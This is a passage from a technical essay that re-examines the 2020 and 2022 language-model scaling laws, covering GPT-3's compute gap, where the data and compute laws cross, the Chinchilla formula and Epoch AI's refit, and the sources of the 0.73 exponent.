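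The compute law gives nearly the same answer. With batches a quarter of the critical size, GPT-3's 3,640 PF-days correspond to a C_min of about 2,900, for which the law predicts a loss of 1.78. So GPT-3 lies far from the curve that assumes finished training and close to the two that don't assume this, as Finnveden's explanation would predict.

A second model makes this agreement less impressive. Finnveden gives a loss of 2.2 for the fourth model, GPT-3 XL. The joint law predicts 2.29 for it, and the training-curve formula 2.38, so both are too high. A better test is how much the loss fell between GPT-3 XL and the largest model, since this cancels any constant percentage difference between OpenAI's two sets of text:

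| | Fall in loss from GPT-3 XL to GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|
| Joint law, training finished | 27% |
| Training-curve formula, training unfinished | 26% |
| Measured, if the largest model's loss was 1.73 | 21% |
| Measured, if the largest model's loss was 1.80 | 18% |

Allowing for unfinished training explains only a small part of the difference. Unless the formula badly underestimates how much learning was left, something else must also be holding back the largest model relative to the smaller one. The 2020 formulas may predict too steep a fall in loss at this scale. The loss of 2.2 is rounded, but even 2.25 would give a measured fall of no more than 23 per cent.

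nostalgebraist also disagrees with Finnveden about the largest model. In the post's account, the smaller GPT-3 models were far from extracting everything in their text, but the full GPT-3 was already close to the limit on its first pass. If so, more passes could not have helped much. The disagreement is partly about what counts as close. The data law gives a limit of 1.64 nats for 300 billion tokens, and GPT-3's loss was between 6 and 10 per cent above it. That is a narrow gap on a graph that covers the whole of training, but it is worth several times the compute.

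### How much of the gap is measurement

The loss of 1.80 nats was read from a graph and may be slightly wrong. The trend fitted to the GPT-3 training curves gives 1.73 nats at the largest model's compute, and Brown and colleagues reported at most a slight departure from that trend. The choice of constants also affects the result, so the table shows GPT-3's actual compute divided by the minimum 6ND for its loss, using each loss value with each of the two published sets of constants.

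| | Loss of 1.80 | Loss of 1.73 |
|---|---|---|
| Constants from the joint fit | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Constants from the separate laws | 2.6 | 1.0 |

With the lower loss and the other constants, the gap disappears. This is probably luck, because the same constants predict a loss of 2.35 for GPT-3 XL, which is further from 2.2 than the joint fit's prediction. Still, Finnveden could reasonably have used this loss and these constants, which together remove the gap he attributed to repeated passes.

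Random variation between training runs adds some uncertainty too. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the final losses of two runs with different random starting points differ by about 0.02 nats, and they put the variation at 0.05 in one set of experiments with a small model. Lowering GPT-3's loss by 0.02 nats would reduce the sixfold gap to just under fivefold, and lowering it by 0.05 would reduce the gap to 3.3-fold.

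The text and training set-up were also different. Kaplan and colleagues averaged their losses over contexts of 1,024 tokens, while GPT-3 used 2,048. They found that tokens later in the context are easier to predict, so the longer context should have lowered GPT-3's loss, and correcting for it would widen the gap. The learning rate may have had the opposite effect. GPT-3's fell to 10 per cent of its peak and stayed there, whereas in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments it fell to zero, so GPT-3 may have missed some of the late improvement, although this applies to all eight models. The different mixture of text could have raised or lowered the loss. But no constant percentage difference can explain why GPT-3 XL is below the curve and the largest model is above it.

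Overfitting is a less likely cause. If the model had memorised the text it saw more than once, its training loss would have fallen further below its validation loss. Brown and colleagues found that this gap grew only minimally with model size and training time.

Unfinished training probably explains some of the gap, but there is little reason to treat the factor of six as a measured property of GPT-3, so multiplying every projected budget by six would be a mistake. It makes more sense to keep the minimum as the estimate and include a factor of up to six in its uncertainty.

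A size law fitted to the GPT-3 results also fits the largest model poorly. Henighan and colleagues give such a law an exponent of 0.070, compared with 0.076 in the earlier paper. Training every model on the same number of tokens would make the slope shallower, but a change of text might do the same. Their line predicts a loss of 1.60 nats for the largest model, well below either reading. They caution that the largest language models were not trained to convergence, so departures from the trend are not necessarily meaningful.

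### Runs too small to follow the curve

Some runs at the small end of the scale lie off the curve because the formulas don't describe them. The joint law fitted poorly on the smallest dataset that Kaplan and colleagues used, which was 1/1,024 of WebText2, or about 2 × 10^7 tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues normally raised the learning rate over the first 3,000 updates before lowering it. With only 40 updates per pass, a model would have gone through the data 75 times before the learning rate peaked, and would have started to memorise the text very early. They suggested that such a small dataset may belong to a different regime. They acknowledged that they had not studied small datasets thoroughly or tried to tune the methods that limit overfitting, and that better methods might change the results.

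The fit to the tiny dataset matters to a GPT-3 projection because points at the far end of a line strongly affect its slope. The two sets of constants give almost the same loss for a very large model trained on the tiny dataset, 4.07 and 4.06 nats, but they give 1.52 and 1.64 nats for 300 billion tokens. If a 5 per cent error on the tiny dataset tilted the line about its point for the full WebText2 dataset, the predicted loss at 300 billion tokens would change by about 2 per cent, and the FLOP budget by about half.

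Very small models cause a similar problem. When Kaplan and colleagues plotted loss against compute, the points formed a lump at about 10^−5 PF-days, where the best model changed from one layer to two. They left one-layer models out of both the compute and size fits. In the size fit, they also left out the largest models, which had not fully converged. Including the excluded models barely changed the constants.

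The lump is far below the range of compute a forecaster needs to predict, since even GPT-3 Small used more than 100,000 times as much. Henighan and colleagues saw the same kind of failure with images and video, where models with roughly 10,000 parameters did worse than the trend. The video models had a context of 4,096 tokens, and they speculate that a model has difficulty when its context contains about as many tokens as the model has parameters.

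Dropping these tiny runs is reasonable, because the reason they lie off the curve doesn't apply to large models. Dropping the largest GPT-3 model would be much harder to defend, because it is the point closest to the range being projected, and without it the family would end at 13 billion parameters.

### Drop, correct or keep

| What the plot shows | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Loss against size: small models are too good and the line is too shallow | All sizes trained on the same number of tokens | Keep the points, but fit a law that includes both size and tokens |
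| Loss against compute: small models lie above the best curve and the line is too steep | Small models trained far beyond the best length for their budget | Correct by using losses from throughout training, not only the final ones |
| The largest model lies above a size law | Training stopped before convergence | Leave it out of a law for converged models, and keep it in one that includes tokens or updates |
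| A run used several times the FLOP inferred from its loss | Unfinished training, a misread loss, or unsuitable constants | Keep it, recheck the loss, try both sets of constants, and carry what remains as uncertainty |
| Every model is off by about the same percentage | Different text, tokens or context length | Correct all the losses by one factor, estimated from several models |
| The fit fails only on the smallest datasets | Very few updates per epoch and early overfitting | Drop them, and report how much the constants change |
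| A lump or bend among the smallest models | One-layer networks, or contexts too long for the model | Drop them, and report how much the constants change |

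## Where the 2020 laws contradict each other

Choosing the best model size for a compute budget also determines how many tokens the model can be trained on. No model trained on that many tokens can reach a lower loss than the data law gives, so the compute law should never give a lower one. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that it does at large enough budgets, so at least one of their formulas must fail there. This conflict led Finnveden to reject the compute law.

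### How the two laws meet

Each token takes 6N FLOP, so a budget of C pays for C/6N tokens. The best model size grows roughly as C_min^0.74, which leaves C_min^0.26 for text. Kaplan and colleagues assumed a run at the critical batch size, which uses twice C_min, and put the number of tokens at

D = 4 × 10^10 × C_min^0.26, with C_min in PF-days

The dataset can't usefully grow faster than this, because the formula already assumes a single pass through the data. Repeating text would mean using fewer distinct tokens.

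Under the data law, loss falls as D^−0.095. If D grows only as C_min^0.26, that loss falls as C_min^−0.025, half as fast as under the compute law, where it falls as C_min^−0.050. Ten times the compute lowers the compute law's loss by 11 per cent but the data law's by less than 6. The table shows the compute law's loss catching up with the data law's. Its token counts come from a slightly different formula in the paper's appendix, 2 × 10^10 × C_min^0.27.

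| C_min (PF-days) | Tokens | Loss from the compute law | Lowest loss the data law allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 billion | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 69 billion | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 830 billion | 1.33 | 1.49 |

The paper's results on overfitting lead to the same problem. A developer with ten times the compute would need about 3.5 times as much text to keep overfitting under control, but compute-efficient training uses only 1.8 times as much. Kaplan and colleagues remarked that such training would apparently eventually overfit even if no text were repeated. The pseudonymous writer Gwern found this less puzzling, since web text is messy and repetitive even after cleaning.

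Kaplan and colleagues placed the crossover point at about 10^4 PF-days, 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. They warned that these values could be off by an order of magnitude in either direction, and described the point as many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3, which appeared a few months later, used 3,640 PF-days, within a factor of three of the crossover value. It had about a sixth of the crossover's parameters and used about a third of its tokens.

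### Recomputing the crossing

To find the crossing, set the two losses equal and take logarithms. With the separate data law and the appendix formula for tokens, this gives

ln C_min = 0.227 / (0.050 − 0.0257)

The numerator is the gap between the logarithms of the two losses at 1 PF-day, and the denominator is the difference between the rates at which they fall. The result is 1.1 × 10^4 PF-days, with 1.2 trillion parameters, 250 billion tokens and a loss of 1.67. These values agree well with the stated crossover, except that the token count is lower.

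Other constants from the same paper put the crossing elsewhere:

| Data law | Formula for tokens | Crossing (PF-days) | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate constants | 2 × 10^10 × C_min^0.27 | 1.1 × 10^4 | 1.67 |
| Separate constants | 4 × 10^10 × C_min^0.26 | 1.1 × 10^5 | 1.49 |
| Joint constants | 2 × 10^10 × C_min^0.27 | 2.6 × 10^5 | 1.42 |
| Joint constants | 4 × 10^10 × C_min^0.26 | 3.3 × 10^6 | 1.26 |

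The highest value is almost 300 times the lowest. The figure of 4 × 10^10 tokens is probably too high, because the paper's best model size at 1 PF-day is 1.3 billion parameters, and dividing the compute by 6N gives 2.2 × 10^10 tokens. The choice between the two data laws remains, and it alone moves the crossing by a factor of more than 20.

The joint constants probably give the better estimate of the limit set by data. The separate data law was fitted to results from a single model. According to the joint law, that model's limited size raised the measured loss by 0.3 per cent on 100 million tokens and by 2.3 per cent on 1 billion. A line through such measurements would be too shallow, and extending it to hundreds of billions of tokens would overestimate the limit. If the joint constants are better, the crossing is nearer 10^5 or 10^6 PF-days than 10^4.

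Small errors in the exponents matter nearly as much. The next table shows how the crossing at 1.1 × 10^4 PF-days moves when each exponent rises or falls by 5 per cent. The loss and the tokens at 1 PF-day stay fixed when the compute exponents change, and the loss on the full WebText2 dataset stays fixed when the data exponent changes.

| Exponent changed by 5 per cent | Lowest crossing (PF-days) | Highest crossing (PF-days) |
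|---|---|---|
| Loss against compute (0.050) | 4,700 | 33,000 |
| Best model size against compute (0.73) | 3,500 | 53,000 |
| Loss against data (0.095) | 7,200 | 18,000 |
| All three at once | 1,400 | 640,000 |

At the low end, GPT-3 would already have been past the crossing. The result is this sensitive because the two lines are nearly parallel on a logarithmic graph, so a small change in either slope moves their intersection a long way.

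Errors of 5 per cent are plausible. Kaplan and colleagues measured a compute exponent of 0.050 but derived 0.054 from their training-curve formula, and the GPT-3 runs gave 0.048. Substituting just these values moves the crossing from 3,000 to 26,000 PF-days. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) warn in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law research, that the equation, training set-up and optimisation method can each affect a fitted law and the conclusions researchers draw from it.

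### Learning more from each token

In October 2020, Henighan and colleagues revisited the contradiction using models that generate small images. They pointed out that two straight lines with different slopes must meet, so the data law, the compute law or the trend in the best model size has to break down at or before the crossing.

"Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling" plots the loss of image models of many sizes against the number of tokens each had processed. The same graph shows the data law, which gives the loss after full training on that many tokens. All the training curves lie above this line, because a model doesn't learn everything it could from a single pass. But the larger the model, the closer its curve comes to the line.

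This suggested the explanation nostalgebraist illustrated with the quarry, that larger models learn more from each token but cannot learn more than the token contains. While much remains to be learned, a developer can lower the loss quickly by enlarging the model, with little extra text, which is why the compute law is so steep. As models grow, their training curves should merge with the data law. After that, a second pass over the same text would bring no benefit, and the loss could fall only as fast as new text allowed. Henighan and colleagues called this a plausible hypothesis but said they did not know for certain how the contradiction is resolved.

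nostalgebraist connected the hypothesis to the rule that a compute-efficient run stops about 10 per cent above the loss the model would eventually reach. A large enough model would get closer than that on its first pass through the text. The developer could then no longer follow the rule, and the reasoning behind the compute law would no longer apply.

Henighan and colleagues made a similar graph for language, showing the training curves of the GPT-3 models and the line given by the 2020 data law. They allowed a margin of 2 per cent around the line for differences in text and context length. The largest model's curve came closest to the line, and nostalgebraist concluded that the reasoning behind the compute law had already failed.

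The graph doesn't show that much. At 300 billion tokens the margin ends at 1.67 nats, and GPT-3's loss was still above that on either reading. With the joint constants the limit is even lower, and GPT-3 would have had much more to learn from the same text.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) gives some theoretical support to the idea that text itself sets the limit. It predicts the data exponent from two measurements of a body of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as they get further apart, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the context gets longer. The theory has no adjustable constants, and its predictions closely matched training runs with two kinds of model on two datasets, TinyStories and WikiText. It also implies that a different mixture of text can have a different exponent, so the WebText2 line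 may not apply to GPT-3.

### Was 1.7 nats the entropy of text?

Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that the crossing might mark the point where a model has extracted all the reliable information in text. The loss there, 1.7 nats, would then be a rough estimate of the entropy of text, also called the irreducible loss.

They also considered the effect of adding random tokens to every context. This would raise the loss by a constant amount, but the noise would affect all the trends equally, so the trends would still cross at the same compute. They concluded that the crossing point might be meaningful even if the loss levelled off before reaching it.

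The image results count against the conjecture. Henighan and colleagues estimated the irreducible loss for images and got nearly the same value from the data trend and the compute trend (2,013 and 2,023 nats for an image of 16 by 16 pixels). They then subtracted these estimates and extended the two trends, which still crossed. For images, the crossing seems to come while models still have something left to learn. They reported that they could not meaningfully estimate the entropy of language, even with the GPT-3 results.

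Later fits don't confirm the conjecture. The Chinchilla study of 2022 fitted an irreducible loss of 1.69 nats, which appears to match it closely, but Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling*, an attempt to replicate that study, describes the fitted formula as a poor fit, and *On AI Scaling* gives the corrected value as 1.82. Neither value properly tests the conjecture, because Chinchilla used different text and different tokens.

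### Would text-only scaling stall?

If the crossing was close, GPT-3's successors would soon need far more text. nostalgebraist concluded that training on text alone would not stay productive much beyond GPT-3, and that a smarter GPT-4 would probably also have to learn from images or other data.

This conclusion also depended on there being little more text to find. The 410 billion tokens of Common Crawl that nostalgebraist treated as practically all the text in the world were only what remained after OpenAI filtered its copy. Later developers found far more text, and MAI-Base-1 was trained on a hundred times as many tokens as GPT-3.

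Gwern was more optimistic. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, he placed the model at about 10^3 PF-days on Kaplan and colleagues' chart and saw plenty of room for improvement. In online comments he put the crossing between 10^4 and 10^6 PF-days, and argued that it was probably towards the upper end because GPT-3 was still exactly on the compute trend. He also suspected that GPT-3's longer context had moved the crossing further away.

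Gwern's arguments for a distant crossing are weaker than the conclusion itself. GPT-3's compute, 3,640 petaflop/s-days, is closer to 10^4 than to 10^3 on a logarithmic scale. GPT-3's position on the trend rules out only a crossing below its own compute, because any model that has not reached the crossing should be on the trend. A longer context would probably lower the loss in both laws, and it would delay the crossing only if it helped the data law more. The joint constants are better evidence for a distant crossing than anything Gwern cited.

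Training continued well past 10^4 PF-days. By the 6ND rule, the Trinity model took about 15,000 PF-days and MAI-Base-1 about 72,000. Gwern therefore looks right to have expected room for improvement, and nostalgebraist's forecast of an early stall looks wrong. But neither run can be used to locate the crossing, because both used at least 60 times as much text as the 2020 split recommends for their compute, which avoids the text shortage that causes the contradiction.

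### Changing laws at the crossover

Finnveden accepted Henighan and colleagues' explanation as the best available, so *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* relies on the joint law and a single pass through the data above the crossover, which he places at a trillion parameters.

The extra compute needed to lower the loss depends heavily on which law applies. Before the crossing, lowering the loss by 10 per cent takes 8 times the compute under the compute law. After the crossing, it would take about 60 times the compute under the data law if the developer kept adding text as slowly as before. Under the joint law, with more of the budget going to text, it takes 11 times.

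However, his figure of a trillion parameters doesn't follow from the constants he used. With the joint constants, the minimum 6ND stays below the compute law's budget until the loss falls to 1.09 nats, which would take about 5 × 10^7 PF-days and a model with 43 trillion parameters. With the separate constants, the two budgets meet at 5 × 10^4 PF-days and about 600 billion parameters, much closer to his figure. The changeover point is therefore very uncertain, although the joint law can still be a reasonable guide to budgets on either side of it.

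Later evidence suggests that the trend in the best model size was wrong. The Chinchilla study, whose law replaced both of these, found that training text should grow as C^0.50. If text grew that fast from the same starting point, and the other exponents stayed the same, the two 2020 laws would not cross until about 10^39 PF-days. Henighan and colleagues had expected the balance to shift towards data near the crossing. Pearce and Song attribute the 0.73 exponent largely to not counting embedding parameters in small models. If they are right, the balance should have shifted long before the crossing. Finnveden's method has text growing as C^0.425, which is much closer to Chinchilla's result than the 2020 split is.

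Pearce and Song's account fits the image models less well. Each colour value is one of only 256, compared with 50,257 for a text token, so an image model has far fewer embeddings to leave out. Yet Henighan and colleagues found almost the same exponent, about 0.74, for images of 16 by 16 pixels.

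## Redoing the budget with the Chinchilla law

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, March 2022) changed how developers split a compute budget. It concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about 3.2 times as large and train it on 3.2 times as much text. The 2020 split called for a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text.

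Most large models of the time had followed GPT-3 and trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, and trained on 270 billion tokens.

### Three ways to find the best size

Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most had over 500 million parameters, whereas many of the models in the 2020 scaling-law study had fewer than 100 million.

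The team estimated the best split in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths each, the longest sixteen times the shortest. They found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute and fitted a power law to the sizes of those models. Second, they fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes on each. For each budget, a plot of final loss against model size forms a valley with the best size at the bottom, because the smallest models lack capacity and the largest have seen too little text. Third, they fitted a single formula to all the final losses and derived the best split from it.

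| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss across training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Valleys at fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The second method gave an exponent of 0.50 for parameters on another collection of web text and 0.53 on computer code. The team also tested the two splits directly at 10^21 FLOP. They trained a model with 4.74 billion parameters, close to the optimal size under the 2020 law, and one with 2.80 billion, close to the optimal size under their own. The smaller model reached a lower loss.

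### Chinchilla against Gopher

The larger test used the compute budget of Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The three methods estimated the best model size for that budget at between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the top of the range and trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

Chinchilla's accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, was 67.6 per cent, against 60.0 for Gopher and 43.9 for GPT-3. On BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, it scored 65.1 per cent, against 54.4 for Gopher. It also predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a public text collection. The team put less weight on the Pile result, because a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen some of the test passages.

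Chinchilla also used a newer optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters), which the team found lowers the loss by itself. By the 6ND rule, it took 17 per cent more compute than Gopher (5.9 × 10^23 FLOP against 5.0 × 10^23). These advantages look small beside a fourfold change in both model size and amount of training text, but the comparison covers only one pair of models, and the team ran no other tests at scales between their small runs and this one.

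### The formula and its best split

The formula behind the third method is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited text.

The Chinchilla formula describes models that see their text about once, while the 2020 joint law describes models that train until they stop improving. There are therefore no extra passes over the text to account for, as there were in Finnveden's calculation, and 6ND is a fair estimate of the compute.

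To find the best split, suppose you make the model 1 per cent larger. With a fixed budget, you must then use 1 per cent less text. The size term falls by α per cent of itself and the text term rises by β per cent of itself. The change is worth making until the two effects are equal:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Replacing D with C/6N and solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

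where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β were equal, both exponents would be one half. So the advice to scale model size and training text in equal proportion is right only if the loss responds about equally steeply to each.

### GPT-3's performance for less compute

With GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00 nats

Under the Chinchilla law, GPT-3's text term is four times its size term, so the model was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Under the 2020 joint law, however, its split between size and text was almost exactly right.

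A model trained with a third of GPT-3's compute could reach the same loss. The part of the loss above E is 0.312 nats. When compute is split optimally between parameters and tokens, the size term makes up β/(α+β) of this, or 0.141 nats, which corresponds to 15 billion parameters. The data term makes up the remaining 0.171 nats, which corresponds to about 1.2 trillion tokens. Training this model would take 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP.

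The loss of 2.00 doesn't conflict with the 1.66 that the joint law predicts for GPT-3, or with the measured loss of 1.73 to 1.80, because the text and the tokens differ. The 2.00 is an estimate for a model of GPT-3's size and training length on DeepMind's dataset, MassiveText, which may be harder or easier to predict than OpenAI's text. Pearce and Song also note that the two studies used different tokenizers, with vocabularies of about 32,000 tokens at DeepMind and 50,257 at OpenAI. If a model's total loss on a sentence is 24 nats, its loss per token is 2.4 nats when the sentence is split into 10 tokens and 2.0 when it is split into 12, although the predictions are equally good.

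Mixing the two loss scales gives absurd budgets. Putting GPT-3's measured loss of 1.80 into the Chinchilla formula gives a minimum training compute of about 300 times GPT-3's. Measuring loss per byte of text, as Hoffmann and colleagues did on the Pile, removes the effect of the tokenizer, but both models still have to be tested on the same text. The saving of two thirds is more reliable than either loss value because both sides of that comparison come from one formula.

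### A hundred times GPT-3's compute

A forecaster shouldn't apply the equal-growth rule to GPT-3 itself. Multiplying its parameters and tokens by ten would give 1.75 trillion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, which keeps GPT-3's 1.7 tokens per parameter and so keeps its mistake. The split has to come from the fitted curves. For 3.14 × 10^25 FLOP, they give:

| Basis | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
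|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 fit of best size to compute | 15 trillion | 350 billion | 0.02 |
| 2020 joint law, minimum 6ND | 2.4 trillion | 2.2 trillion | 0.9 |
| 2022, training curves | 500 billion | 10.5 trillion | 21 |
| 2022, fixed budgets | 450 billion | 11.6 trillion | 26 |
| 2022, formula as printed | 196 billion | 27 trillion | 136 |

All three 2022 methods give a much smaller model and much more text than the 2020 laws. The model size from the printed formula differs from those of the other two methods by more than a factor of two, even though its exponent of 0.46 looks close to theirs. Small differences in the exponent matter at this budget, which is 10,000 times the largest one in the fixed-budget experiments.

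Hoffmann and colleagues knew that the third method favoured smaller models. They attributed this to a slight curvature in the relation between compute and the best model size. The curvature affected the third method more than the others because its fit gave more weight to the larger runs.

### The refit

Epoch AI found a simpler explanation, which was that the fit had gone wrong. The 2022 paper didn't include its raw data, so Epoch recovered 245 runs from one of its graphs, reading model size and compute from each point's position and loss from its colour. The recovered losses are accurate to within about 0.01 nats. Epoch excluded five runs that used very little text for their model size and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

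| | As printed in 2022 | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Exponent for parameters | 0.46 | 0.51 |

There were two errors. The paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the text term by about 13 per cent for a run on 100 billion tokens. The original fitting program also stopped before finding the best constants. It was meant to minimise the sum of the errors over all runs, but the team gave it the average, which made each improvement hundreds of times smaller and so ended the search too soon. The 2022 team confirmed this.

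The early stop also explains why the paper's range for the parameter exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was suspiciously narrow. Epoch AI calculated that a range that narrow would take about 600,000 training runs.

With the refit, the best split for 100 times GPT-3's compute is about 560 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion tokens, or 17 tokens per parameter. That agrees with the first two methods, so the disagreement needed no curvature to explain it. The saving on GPT-3 shrinks, though:

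| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Share of GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 15 billion | 1.2 trillion | 34% |
| Before rounding | 20 billion | 1.1 trillion | 42% |
| Refit | 41 billion | 780 billion | 61% |

Choosing the wrong split does less harm than the difference in sizes suggests. Under the refit, the model with 196 billion parameters and 27 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.900, against 1.894 for the best split. The best split would reach 1.900 with about two thirds of the budget. The split from the 2020 joint law would waste about half the budget. With 15 trillion parameters and 350 billion tokens, the developer would get a loss that the best split reaches with only 4 per cent of the budget. The loss from the 2020 fit's split may be even higher than this estimate, since the five runs that Epoch set aside had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some of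 them had losses up to 70 per cent higher than other models with similar compute.

The constants matter far more when the projection starts from a target loss. This table gives the least compute that reaches each target on DeepMind's text:

| Target loss | Constants as printed | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 1.90 | 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1.85 | 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP |

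At 1.85 nats, the budgets differ by a factor of about 460. Most of the gap comes from E, the irreducible loss, because the compute depends on how far the target lies above E, and in the refit that distance is only 0.033 nats. Epoch gives E a standard error of 0.03, which is nearly as large. A forecaster who has a good idea of how to divide a budget can therefore still have almost no idea how large a budget such a target needs.

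Even the split is uncertain at large scale. For runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, Epoch AI found that the data are consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. At 10^26 FLOP, a ratio of 4 gives a model with 2 trillion parameters, and a ratio of 40 gives one with 650 billion.

### How much error the split can absorb

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) identifies another problem in the 2022 paper, which lists each model's parameter count and dimensions. A standard calculation from the dimensions gives a different count for all 50 models. The average difference is 7.4 per cent and the largest is 15.2 per cent. A modified formula, which assumes five matrices in each attention layer instead of four, reproduces 44 of the published counts.

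They repeated Epoch's fit with all three sets of counts and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time. They then distorted the counts on purpose. Multiplying every count by the same number changes the best ratio but leaves it constant as compute grows. Adding the same number to every count makes the best ratio change as compute grows, because the addition changes small models by a larger percentage than big ones. Leaving out embeddings causes a similar distortion.

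Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on the Chinchilla recommendations. That seems right for splitting compute between parameters and tokens, but their results are less reassuring for loss targets. As they varied the constant added to each model's parameter count from minus 40 million to plus 40 million, the fitted E rose from 1.57 to 1.90. Those constants are extreme, since the smallest model had only 42 million parameters, but much smaller changes in E would substantially alter the budgets above. Their analysis also reuses the losses from 2022, so it can't detect a fault in the training runs.

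### Where the 2020 exponent came from

In 2024, two groups tried to explain why Kaplan and colleagues had measured an exponent of 0.73. Pearce and Song attributed it to the embedding parameters, which the earlier study had left out of its counts. By their formula, embeddings make up half of a model with 20 million parameters in total but under 5 per cent of one with a billion. The relation between compute and the best model size, counted without embeddings, is therefore a curve, and a straight line fitted to its lower part is too steep for the rest.

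Pearce and Song also reconciled the two studies' exponents for loss against compute. Before converting its measurements to C_min, the 2020 team found that loss falls with an exponent of 0.057. In the Chinchilla law, the part of the loss above E falls with an exponent of 0.155 or 0.178, depending on the constants. Pearce and Song got 0.066 to 0.069 when they simulated small Chinchilla models, left out the embeddings and fitted a line with no irreducible loss. So most of the difference also comes from fitting a different kind of curve to a different range.

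In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters. They started with a set-up close to the 2020 one and then corrected one feature at a time. Their analysis covers more than 900 runs on two datasets.

| Set-up | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
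| Close to the 2020 set-up | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Final layer's compute included | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Warm-up shortened | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Optimiser tuned for each size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The table starts well above 0.73 because the 2020 team's raw measurement was 0.88, and 0.73 was the value after conversion to C_min.

Kaplan and colleagues left out the final layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, when they calculated compute. Their figures were therefore too low by about 10 per cent for the larger models and 90 per cent for the smallest.

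In the 2020 experiments, the learning rate rose during a warm-up of 3,000 updates, which took 1.57 billion tokens for every model. Many small models should have finished training before the warm-up ended. They needed extra text to complete it, so the estimate of the best amount of text was too high at small budgets. The estimate then hardly grew at larger budgets, which made it seem that nearly all the extra compute should go toward more parameters. Porian's team made the warm-up proportional to model size.

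The last correction is to the batch size and other optimiser settings. With 524,288 tokens in each batch, the best small models were trained for only a few hundred updates, which is probably too few. Choosing the settings separately for each model size brought the exponent to about 0.5.

Hoffmann and colleagues had instead attributed the difference in exponents to the learning-rate schedule, which the 2020 team had set for runs of 131 billion tokens. A schedule that long raises the losses measured early in a run, but it explains little of the difference. Matching the schedule to each run lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and Porian and colleagues recovered the Chinchilla result with a constant learning rate. Pearce and Song's much smaller experiments also support the conclusion that the schedule had little effect on the exponent.

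The long warm-up may also explain why the image models of Henighan and colleagues gave nearly the same exponent as the 2020 language models. According to Porian and colleagues, the image-model study used the same long warm-up and the same method of counting compute as the 2020 work.

All of these faults matter less as models grow. Researchers still disagree on the exact value of the corrected exponent. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, measured 0.578 on OpenWebText2 and attributed the higher value to the quality of the text. Porian's team got 0.518 on the same dataset and suspects that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the data. Over a hundredfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.578 instead of 0.50 would make the best model about 40 per cent larger.

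### Training past the optimum

The Chinchilla split minimises the cost of training, but a developer also pays each time somebody uses the model. Processing one token takes about 2N FLOP, so a model that handles T tokens during its lifetime costs

6ND + 2NT

in total. The second part depends on the size of the model and not on how long it trained, which favours a smaller model trained on more text.

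According to the refit, a model with 41 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens would match GPT-3's predicted loss with the least training compute. A model half that size could reach the same loss with 2 trillion tokens, or 96 per parameter. It would take 26 per cent more compute to train but half as much to run, so the saving would offset the extra training compute after about 1.2 trillion tokens of use. The saving is limited because a model with fewer than 6 billion parameters could never reach that loss, however long it trained.

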